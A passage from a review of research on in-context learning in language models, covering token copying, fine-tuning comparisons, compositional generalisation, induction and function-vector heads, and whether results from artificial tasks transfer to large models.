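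*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested language models on a simpler task, predicting the next symbol in artificial languages generated from random finite automata. The models again did poorly, scoring worse than n-gram models, which only count which symbols followed each short sequence. Liu and colleagues had found that LLaMA-2 came close to such a counting method on four-state Markov chains, so success on small chains does not extend to every random language.

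### Copying random tokens

The simplest task in Niu and colleagues' study resembles Olsson and colleagues' test with repeated random tokens. The prompt contains ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first ten again, and the model must produce the target. Niu and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. The model with 160 million parameters succeeded in 52 per cent of cases, and every model with at least 410 million succeeded in about 99 per cent or more.

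Small changes to the task made it much harder. Pythia-12B's accuracy fell to 71 per cent when ten extra random tokens, different each time, interrupted the pattern. In another task, each example listed four words and then repeated the one at a fixed position, such as the second. Pythia-12B scored 78 per cent for the first position and 90 per cent for the last, but only 22 per cent for the second and 30 per cent for the third. Choosing one of the four words at random would score 25 per cent.

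Copying was also less accurate with rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated frequency from a token's number in the vocabulary, because the usual method of building a vocabulary adds common character sequences first. Accuracy and token number had a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia-12B, and were strongly correlated for models of every size. From this, they conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, since a symbolic algorithm would work equally well for all symbols. They use this to dispute Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads complete a repeated pattern whatever its tokens are.

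The frequency effect contradicts the literal claim, but the network could still contain an algorithm. An induction head compares tokens by their internal vectors. If training produced worse vectors for rare tokens, the same matching procedure would make more mistakes with them. Changing the vectors while leaving the attention heads alone would help show whether the mistakes come from the procedure or its inputs.

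Niu and colleagues also tracked this ability during training. Pythia-12B copied almost nothing up to step 512. By step 1,000 it could copy some patterns, mainly those made of frequent tokens, and between steps 2,000 and 4,000 the gap between frequent and rare tokens narrowed but did not close. Performance on the harder tasks improved more gradually. The jump in copying may appear partly because no checkpoints were saved between steps 512 and 1,000, though it was also visible in the log-probability of the correct token, which changes more smoothly than accuracy.

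The differences between easy and hard versions of a task usually lasted until the end of training, and Niu and colleagues consider them inherent to in-context learning. The Pythia models are limited evidence for this, since they were trained on only 300 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 scored 94 per cent on the interrupted patterns, compared with 71 for Pythia-12B. But it scored only 40 and 34 per cent on the middle positions of the four-word lists, so at least some of the weaknesses also occur in a stronger model.

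### The same examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Experiments with random tokens show that a model can learn something from its prompt, but not how this learning differs from changing the weights, which was the point of the dispute between Dai and colleagues and Shen and colleagues. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in Llama-3-8B, using the same examples for both. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divided the pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". The angle of the line changed from task to task. For each number of examples, up to 200 per class, the researchers either put the examples in a prompt or fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, then tested the model on all 10,000 possible inputs.

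Both methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but they made different mistakes. With few examples in the prompt, the model tended to give the same label to inputs that shared a number with an example. It also tended to divide the inputs according to which of the two numbers was larger. If the true boundary runs through the middle of the grid at 30°, for example, the pair (80, 72) lies above the line even though its second number is smaller than its first. A model that compares the two numbers therefore misclassifies it.

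Across many example sets, the model overestimated an angle of 30° and underestimated one of 60°, which is consistent with a pull towards the 45° diagonal. Fine-tuned models also did better with boundaries at 0°, 45° and 90°, but their pull towards the diagonal was weaker. The same tendencies appeared in Qwen and Gemma models, so they are probably not specific to one model. They also appeared, less strongly, when adjectives ordered from bad to good replaced the numbers.

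The order of the examples mattered when the labels formed a simple pattern. If "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated and the last example was "Rud", the model answered "Baz" to every query, even for inputs whose correct label was in the prompt. A repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no effect. De Wynter found that reshuffling the examples changed accuracy only slightly, which is consistent with this because a random order rarely produces such a regular pattern. The model's error may be rational, since the rule "labels alternate" fits every example in the prompt.

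After fine-tuning, the model's activations for all inputs formed two clusters by the middle layers, one for each label, whereas with examples in the prompt they continued to distinguish individual inputs. Fine-tuning only small added matrices reduced the clustering but did not remove it. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise poorly, but acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation.

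They interpret the results as inference with a prior from pretraining, not as literal gradient descent. The different errors are good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to the kinds of fine-tuning they tried. But as in Shen and colleagues' study, the comparison cannot rule out gradient descent on a small internal model.

### Copying an example or applying a rule

Accuracy can hide a difference in method when two ways of using a prompt lead to the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task with made-up words in which the two ways lead to different answers. In one of their prompts, four word endings have these meanings:

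| Meaning | Ending |
|---|---|
| small | -il |
| big | -or |
| one | -um |
| many | -nak |

The prompt shows each ending on its own and then three of the four combinations: gib-il-um for "small one", vok-il-nak for "small many" and zud-or-um for "big one". The model must supply the "big many" form of a new word, wug. Combining the endings defined for "big" and "many" gives wug-or-nak, while copying both endings from the closest example, zud-or-um, gives wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot memorise them.

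Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the copied form, p_c, and the correct form, p_r:

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

If a model gives the copied form a probability of 0.03 and the correct form 0.01, P(copy) is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Of the 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between. The team also measured how often the correct form was the most probable of the four possible combinations, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. They also measured how often the model wrote the correct form when it was given no options.

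| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Model writes correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Larger models did better within the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, but size alone does not explain the ranking. Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions, while Pythia-12B copied despite having seven times as many parameters.

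To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to particular tokens and measured the effect on the margin log p_r − log p_c, which is positive when the model favours the correct form. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking attention to the ending in the closest example (-um for wug) raised the margin from −2.1 to +2.6. In Qwen3-8B, blocking attention to the requested value (the word "many" in the query) lowered it from +8.9 to −1.5. Each intervention reversed the model's preference, while blocking attention to unrelated lines had little effect, so these tokens cause the difference in probability.

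However, removing the pull of the closest example does not let a model build the missing form. In a further test, the team replaced the activations at the requested value with those from a prompt that asked for the other value. The Pythia models then often wrote the new form if the prompt had shown that combination, but hardly ever if it had not. They could therefore read the query but not combine the two definitions.

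### The order of changes during training

Yang and colleagues repeated these measurements on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They defined the requested value as having gained control when blocking it changed the margin more than blocking the closest example's ending did. For the other abilities, they fitted a smooth curve to the scores and recorded when it passed a fixed threshold.

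| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first attribute | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second attribute | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains control | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the correct form first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
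| Writes the correct form in 15% of cases | 3.6 trillion |

The model had thus learned each part of the task long before it could combine them. On a new set of prompts, control changed in the same interval, and accuracy rose above chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

The long delay between control and accuracy depends partly on how the test measures success. A model that always ranks the copied form first scores 0 per cent, so a score of 25 per cent already means overcoming the misleading example in a quarter of cases. P(copy), a more sensitive measure, changed sooner, falling below 0.5 at the 630-billion-token checkpoint, where the requested value also first had control. For this model, the results show that a preference for the correct form develops well before reliable answers, but they do not clearly separate the change in control from the change in preference.

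In two other training runs, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, control changed before preference did and before accuracy passed chance. Yang and colleagues followed 17 runs, of which seven ended above chance. Only OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma met all six of their criteria for the expected order. In an older OLMo run, accuracy passed chance at about 1.6 trillion tokens, while control moved back and forth until 2.3 trillion. When the researchers replaced the word endings with arbitrary codes, control changed in OLMo-2-7B at about the same time as accuracy passed chance. The expected order is therefore common in these runs but not necessary.

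### What further training changed

Checkpoints show when an ability appears but not which training text produced it. Yang and colleagues therefore continued training small models on different texts. One was SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model that mostly copied the closest example. In one version, 3 per cent of the training text was artificial documents that defined endings and then gave exercises in combining them. None of the words or endings in these documents occurred in the test. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero. After a billion tokens, the model wrote the correct form in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent after the same amount of ordinary text. Its loss on general text barely changed.

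When the researchers instead added real passages that defined a term and used it later, the model continued to copy. They also tried to discourage copying in the smaller SmolLM2-360M by penalising ten attention heads for attending to the ending of the closest example. These heads eventually almost ignored it, but the model never wrote the correct form.

Practice in building combinations absent from the prompt also made little difference. In one version of the artificial documents for SmolLM2-360M, every combination that a document required had already appeared in it on another word. The two runs with this version ended with 65 and 77 per cent correct forms, against 71 and 84 per cent when the documents required missing combinations. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeated practice in answering a query from temporary definitions, which both versions provide.

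The improvement was limited to prompts similar in form to the training documents. SmolLM2-360M also improved when codes or endings from Southern Quechua replaced the invented ones, but the prompts still had the same structure. The team then trained small added matrices for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five wrote at least 91 per cent of the forms correctly, but none met the team's criterion for improvement on other tests of combining rules. OLMo-2-7B's score fell by 17 to 22 percentage points on one of these tests, which requires translating commands into sequences of actions.

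Another kind of training text produced the opposite pattern of results. A language model rewrote real passages as exercises, each containing a definition of a label, term or rule and a question that the definition answers. Fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises improved its classification of unfamiliar texts when the prompt used made-up labels. Compared with fine-tuning on the original passages, accuracy rose by 17.6 percentage points on a dataset of questions, 17.2 on encyclopedia entries and 3.7 on Yahoo questions. Accuracy also rose when the prompt swapped the labels' meanings. But the model did no better on the made-up words, and it lost a few points on some tests of relational reasoning.

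These results qualify Wei and co-workers' finding that large models follow new or swapped labels more easily than small ones. A model with fewer than 2 billion parameters can get better at this with a modest amount of suitable training. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model transfers the use of the prompt that its training rewarded, and that in-context learning consists of several abilities that develop at different rates. The experiments support this for models of up to 8 billion parameters and training texts with a narrow format. Training on more varied documents might produce broader transfer.

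### Uncontrolled differences between models

Unlike small networks trained for a controlled experiment, released language models differ in many properties at once. Pythia-12B and Qwen3-8B, at opposite ends of Yang and colleagues' ranking, have different training text, vocabularies and designs. A longer training run is not sufficient to change control, since Amber-7B still copied after 1.3 trillion tokens and OLMoE after 5 trillion. The amount of training may still contribute to the ranking, because the Pythia runs ended at 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B had processed when its control changed.

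Even within one training run, an improvement can have several causes. OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct form first in 53 per cent of cases at the end of its main training stage, and in 64 per cent after 5 billion more tokens of a second stage. The developers changed the mixture of training text between the stages, so Yang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the new mixture from that of additional training.

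How a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. When each Quechua ending was a separate token, Qwen3-8B almost always ranked the correct form first. In standard spelling, where a token can combine part of the word with part of its ending, it did so in 42 per cent of cases, and most other models did so in at most 10 per cent.

Using random tokens and invented words keeps particular answers out of the training data, but not familiar kinds of pattern. Repeated strings, alternating labels and comparisons of two numbers are all common in text. Researchers do not know how often each pattern appeared in a given model's training data, so the best possible score is unknown, as it is for natural text.

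Studies of how in-context learning develops during training also depend on what developers publish. The first public checkpoint of Marin-8B already ranked the correct form first more often than chance, so researchers cannot determine from the public checkpoints when the change occurred in that run. The largest models that Yang and colleagues followed through training had 12 and 13 billion parameters, and the final versions of these models are far from the strongest in use. Developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights and intermediate checkpoints private, so outside researchers can test the models' answers but cannot block attention inside the models or observe how they learned to use a prompt.

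## Do results from artificial tasks predict results in language models?

A result from an artificial task can carry over to language models at three levels. At the weakest, both networks behave the same way. For example, the errors of Akata and colleagues' language models approached those of Gaussian-process regression, much as small transformers can match ridge regression. At a stronger level, both networks use the same mechanism. Showing this takes evidence from inside both, because different algorithms can give the same answers, as in the dispute over gradient descent. At the strongest level, the result correctly predicts something about a language model that nobody has trained yet. This is a stricter test because the prediction can fail, whereas researchers who compare finished models can usually find some resemblance.

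*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) adopts the working assumption that networks trained only on input–output pairs learn in context in a fundamentally different way from models trained on natural data. It notes that a network trained on linear and cosine functions fails on compositions of the two, whereas language models can handle many kinds of problem. If the assumption is right, every result about small networks needs to be tested separately in language models.

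### Recall in attention and convolution models

The clearest success of artificial tasks has been in comparing architectures. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A convolution needs less computation and mixes earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back they are. A gated convolution also multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a transformed copy of the input.

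Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (*Zoology*, 2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. (A different Arora worked on the Bayesian scaling laws.) They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The best gated convolution models had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than those of attention models.

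Much of the gap came from associative recall, which means completing a pair that occurred earlier in the text. After one mention of "Tim Rice", for example, a later "Tim" makes "Rice" likely. Arora and colleagues counted a token as recall if it completed such a pair and the pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. Such tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the total but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Hyena, a gated convolution.

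The share can be calculated from the perplexities. A Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a perplexity of 5.00 on recall tokens, compared with 2.16 for attention. The difference in logarithms is 0.84, and multiplying it by 0.064 gives 0.054, about the same as the overall difference of 0.052. For a Hyena model with 358 million parameters, however, the published perplexities give a share of about 65 per cent, not the 98 per cent listed, so the average is approximate.

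Researchers had used an artificial task to design these architectures, but it did not predict this result. The task lists letter–number pairs from a small vocabulary and ends with a single query. Gated convolutions solve it perfectly, which wrongly suggested that they would match attention on text. Arora and colleagues therefore built a version with many queries at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. A short prompt might list A 4 B 3 C 6, followed by the queries A, C and B, and the model must give the number paired with each.

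On the new task, two-layer attention models with internal vectors of 64 numbers succeeded at every sequence length up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed vectors at least as long as the sequence to get more than 90 per cent right. A convolution's weights are fixed for each distance, but the distance between a query and its earlier match changes from prompt to prompt. Attention compares tokens, so it can find the match at any distance.

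Arora and colleagues designed this task to reproduce a gap they had already seen, so its agreement with that gap is not a prediction. Their next experiment was a better test. If the gap comes from convolutions' poor recall, adding attention only at tokens that have occurred before should close most of it. They trained new models with about 360 million parameters, adding some attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution.

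| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| With attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed 94 per cent of the overall gap, while attention at random tokens closed none. The prediction therefore held for new language models, though only small ones. Allowing attention at all tokens gained almost another point, mostly outside the recall category, so attention helps a text model with more than recalling exact pairs.

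### From random languages to n-gram heads

Recall needs only one earlier match, but continuing a text usually requires combining many. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this harder problem in *In-Context Language Learning*, using random formal languages. A small machine with 4 to 12 states generates each language. In each state, it chooses with equal probability among one to four symbols, and the choice determines the next state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the network predicts each next symbol. None of the test languages appeared in training.

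Transformers clearly outperformed nine other designs, including recurrent, convolutional and linear-attention networks. Most of these other designs did worse than simple counting methods unless they had very large training sets. The older recall task could hardly have revealed this difference, because every design except one succeeded at it after 5,000 training examples.

In an eight-layer transformer, two early heads attended to the previous token, and a later head, which Akyürek and colleagues call an n-gram head, attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair of symbols. In the sequence A B C D B E A B, an ordinary induction head at the final B attends to both C and E, because each followed a B, while an n-gram head that matches two symbols attends only to C, which followed A B.

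The outputs of a 12-layer transformer also suggested that it was counting. Their distance from other predictions was measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a method that counts triples of symbols and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only the counts and learned how to combine them.

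Akyürek and colleagues then built the mechanism into other models. They added a layer with a fixed attention pattern that finds earlier matches, so training only has to determine how to use the tokens it finds. The layer improved recurrent and convolutional networks on the formal languages. In text models with 340 million parameters, it lowered perplexity by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7 per cent.

The improvement is another successful prediction, because a finding about artificial languages led to a better design for text. It does not show that ordinary language models contain the same heads, because a layer that finds repeated phrases could help any text model, including one that normally handles repetition differently.

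### State-space models

A state-space model reads a sequence step by step and stores the past in a hidden state of fixed size. In selective versions such as Mamba, the input determines how the state changes. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) tested a simplified selective model on noisy observations of a hidden linear system. They argue that the model can implement the Kalman filter, the classical method for tracking such a system, and that after training on many systems, its predictions approach the Bayes-optimal ones as prompts get longer. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights.

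They also claim an advantage over transformers when successive noise terms are correlated. The penalty for ignoring a correlation of α grows like 1/(1 − α²), so raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the penalty almost ten times as large. But the argument represents transformers with a formula that predicts little more than the average of earlier observations. A real transformer receives information about position and can use the order of the data, so the proof does not show that transformers in general are at a disadvantage.

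In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, transformers beat Mamba, among other models. A model can track a system by compressing the past into a running summary, but recall requires it to keep every pair. An artificial task can therefore favour either architecture, and Zhang and Xing report no results on natural text that would show which task better predicts results in language models. Their only text-like test used characters from a Markov chain.

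### Function vectors and induction heads

Induction heads are one explanation of how language models learn from worked examples. The main alternative is the task vector or function vector, an internal activation that summarises the task in the prompt. Todd and co-workers and Hendel and co-workers discovered these vectors independently. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use three steps to find the attention heads that produce them.

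1. They run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and record each head's average output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the example pairs, so that the prompts no longer show the task.
3. They replace one head's output with the average from the first step. The rise in the probability of the correct answer is that head's score.

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 with shuffled examples and 0.12 after the replacement, the score is 0.07. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In most models, adding this vector to the activations recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

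The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the 2 per cent of heads with the highest function-vector scores included none of the 2 per cent with the highest induction scores. The two scores were still correlated, since function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 per cent of all heads.

Induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated across heads, which affects experiments that switch heads off. Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads reduced accuracy on worked examples more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test without removing any heads that scored highly on both measures. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing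 function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The tasks used to select heads differed from those used to measure accuracy, but the function-vector score measures a head's effect on answers to few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Even so, if induction heads were the main mechanism, removing them should have reduced accuracy more.

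Yin and Steinhardt trace much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues to the two meanings of in-context learning. On Olsson and colleagues' score, which compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above about 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. That score can also mislead, since Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads from small attention-only models seemed to increase in-context learning. They think removing the heads made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for the context to help with.

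The accounts built on Markov chains and labelled items therefore carry over to copying and to the use of repetition in text, but not to few-shot accuracy in larger models. This may be because the correct symbol or label in the artificial tasks is usually in the prompt, so an attention head can solve them by finding and copying it. When the task is to give the opposite of a new word, the answer is not in the prompt, and the model has to combine the task with knowledge stored in its weights.

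Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may still help function-vector heads develop. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Suppressing induction heads during training could test their suggestion.

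### A regression theory tested in Llama

Results on regression tasks may explain why a function vector can be compact. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies low-rank tasks like those of Takanami and colleagues, in which all weight vectors lie in one small subspace. It shows that the ridge regression prediction splits exactly into a part that depends on the coordinates within that subspace and a leakage term from the other directions.

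By analogy, a language model that infers one of several related tasks should represent that task in a small part of its activation space. Tang and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with prompts whose examples shared a factual relation. They corrupted the prompts so that the examples no longer agreed on one relation, then restored the original activations in a subspace of 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. This recovered 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Inserting the activations for a different relation changed the answers to fit that relation, and random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

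These interventions are good evidence for a compact representation of the task. They are weaker evidence for the regression theory, because function vectors had already suggested such a representation and other theories would predict one too. Tang and colleagues say that the theory motivates the hypothesis but does not prove how a transformer works.

### Do particular data statistics produce the ability?

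Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters suggested that bursty data with many rare classes favour learning from the prompt. Natural language has these properties, but other kinds of data may have them too. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T) in DNA sequences, with the Qwen3 language models.

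The tasks were 100 functions that turn one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it or flipping certain bits. Two randomly chosen DNA letters represented 0 and 1 for Evo2, and two random digits did for Qwen3. In both model families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same amount. With one example, Evo2 did far worse than always guessing the most common output. Evo2 was best at copying and local changes, whereas Qwen3 did better when the answer depended on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string.

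Breslow and colleagues conclude that in-context learning comes from large-scale prediction of data rich in patterns, rather than from anything peculiar to human language. Their results show that training on language is unnecessary. But Evo2 was trained on genomes, which, like language, contain repeated motifs and long-range dependencies, so it may have learned from some of the same statistics as a language model. Testing whether a given statistic matters requires changing it while keeping the rest of the data as similar as possible.

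Sabry and Belz (2025) made such a change in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, and inserted short snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice in the same order. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse or mixed the two orders. The probability of a snippet before each passage fell steadily from 50 per cent at the start of training to zero at the end. Every model of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

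In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers of the trained network. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger induction heads, and in earlier layers, so the claim that the snippets "reliably" increase induction activity is too broad. Snippets with reversed copies produced almost no heads that copy backwards. Evidently, a pattern in the data is not enough for the corresponding mechanism to form, at least with this amount of snippet data.

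Few-shot performance did not improve consistently. The average over 14 standard benchmarks was 24.2 for the largest model trained on natural text and at best 24.3 with snippets. These benchmarks could hardly have shown a difference, since a model with only 0.13 billion parameters trained on natural text already averaged 22.7. On 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing or capitalising a word, the largest model did clearly better without snippets. Training without snippets also gave a lower perplexity on ordinary text (14.1 compared with 14.9).

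When Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction heads in each layer of the largest models, the score on the simpler tasks fell by 19.5 per cent in models trained on natural text and by 14.5 per cent in those trained with forward copies. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent, respectively. They infer that the snippets created redundant heads that the model depended on less. The experiment did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors, so the losses do not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt's results.

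The failure of the snippets is evidence against the simple idea that more repetition improves learning from examples. It does not rule out that training data matters, because the snippets had no meaning and displaced natural text. Yang and colleagues' artificial documents, which gave practice in applying temporary definitions, greatly improved that skill.

### Artificial tasks with stored facts and competing cues

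Most artificial tasks require a network to remember nothing from training except how to solve them. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that also requires facts learned in training. In the paper's example, the correct completion of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," is "Greece". The model has to infer that the examples concern countries, not dates or styles, and then recall which country the Parthenon is in.

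In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. Every training sequence described one subject, and filler tokens before each attribute indicated its type. The network learned the facts but scored almost zero on lists of pairs without filler. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, it also succeeded on the other half, and compact representations of the attribute type appeared. Lists with a few filler tokens had the same effect.

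Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining on such descriptions does not suffice for contextual recall. Language models may not need a separate training stage, because ordinary text contains lists and tables that compare subjects. Llama-3-8B could use prompts from Tang and colleagues that required a similar inference. The artificial pretraining data never required comparing subjects, so the failure is probably due more to those data than to pretraining in general.

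*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) combines recall with regression. In its task, a hidden matrix U turns each five-number vector in a series into the next, x → Ux. The prompt alternates between segments of several such series, and a label marks which series is resuming. The network must use the label to predict the first vector after it, but can predict the second without the label by recognising the series from the first.

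The network learned to continue a resumed series well before it learned to restart one, although the label seems the more obvious clue to a person. Separate circuits handled the two predictions. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in checkpoints of the existing OLMo language models on a translation task, where predictions of the answer's second token improved before those of the first. The cause may differ, because ordinary knowledge of the language is often enough to predict the rest of a translated word from its first piece.

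*Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall* (2025) uses the same family of tasks to argue more broadly that whether an ability appears depends largely on the pretraining loss. On this view, a large model and a small one should have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, however long each has trained. At least three abilities emerged in the artificial task, but that alone does not establish the link between loss and ability in language models. The link also cannot hold for every kind of data, because in Singh and colleagues' networks the loss kept falling while in-context learning first rose and then faded.

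### Grades of transfer by claim

| Claim | Evidence in small models | Evidence in language models | Grade of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions lack efficient recall | They need vectors as long as the sequence; attention does not | Adding attention at repeated tokens closes 94% of the perplexity gap | Successful prediction |
| N-gram heads help prediction | Transformers develop them on random languages | Built-in heads lower perplexity by up to 6.7% | Successful prediction |
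| Selective state-space models approach the optimal predictor | Proof and tests on hidden linear systems | None on natural text | None shown |
| Induction heads drive in-context learning | They solve Markov and labelled-item tasks | They help with later tokens, but few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads | Same mechanism for copying only |
| The network represents the task compactly | Regression theory; compact codes after fine-tuning on invented facts | 68–73 of 4,096 dimensions recover 78.8% of lost accuracy | Same mechanism, in part |
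| Repetition in the data produces the ability | Bursty data favour using the prompt | Copied snippets bring no consistent few-shot gain | None shown |
| Continuing a task develops before starting it | Separate circuits, learned at different times | OLMo shows a similar gap in translation | Same behaviour |
| Recalling facts from paired examples needs fine-tuning | Pretraining on single subjects is not enough | Llama-3-8B can use similar prompts | None shown |
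| The pretraining loss determines when abilities appear | Several abilities emerge in one task; fading is a counterexample | No direct test | None shown |
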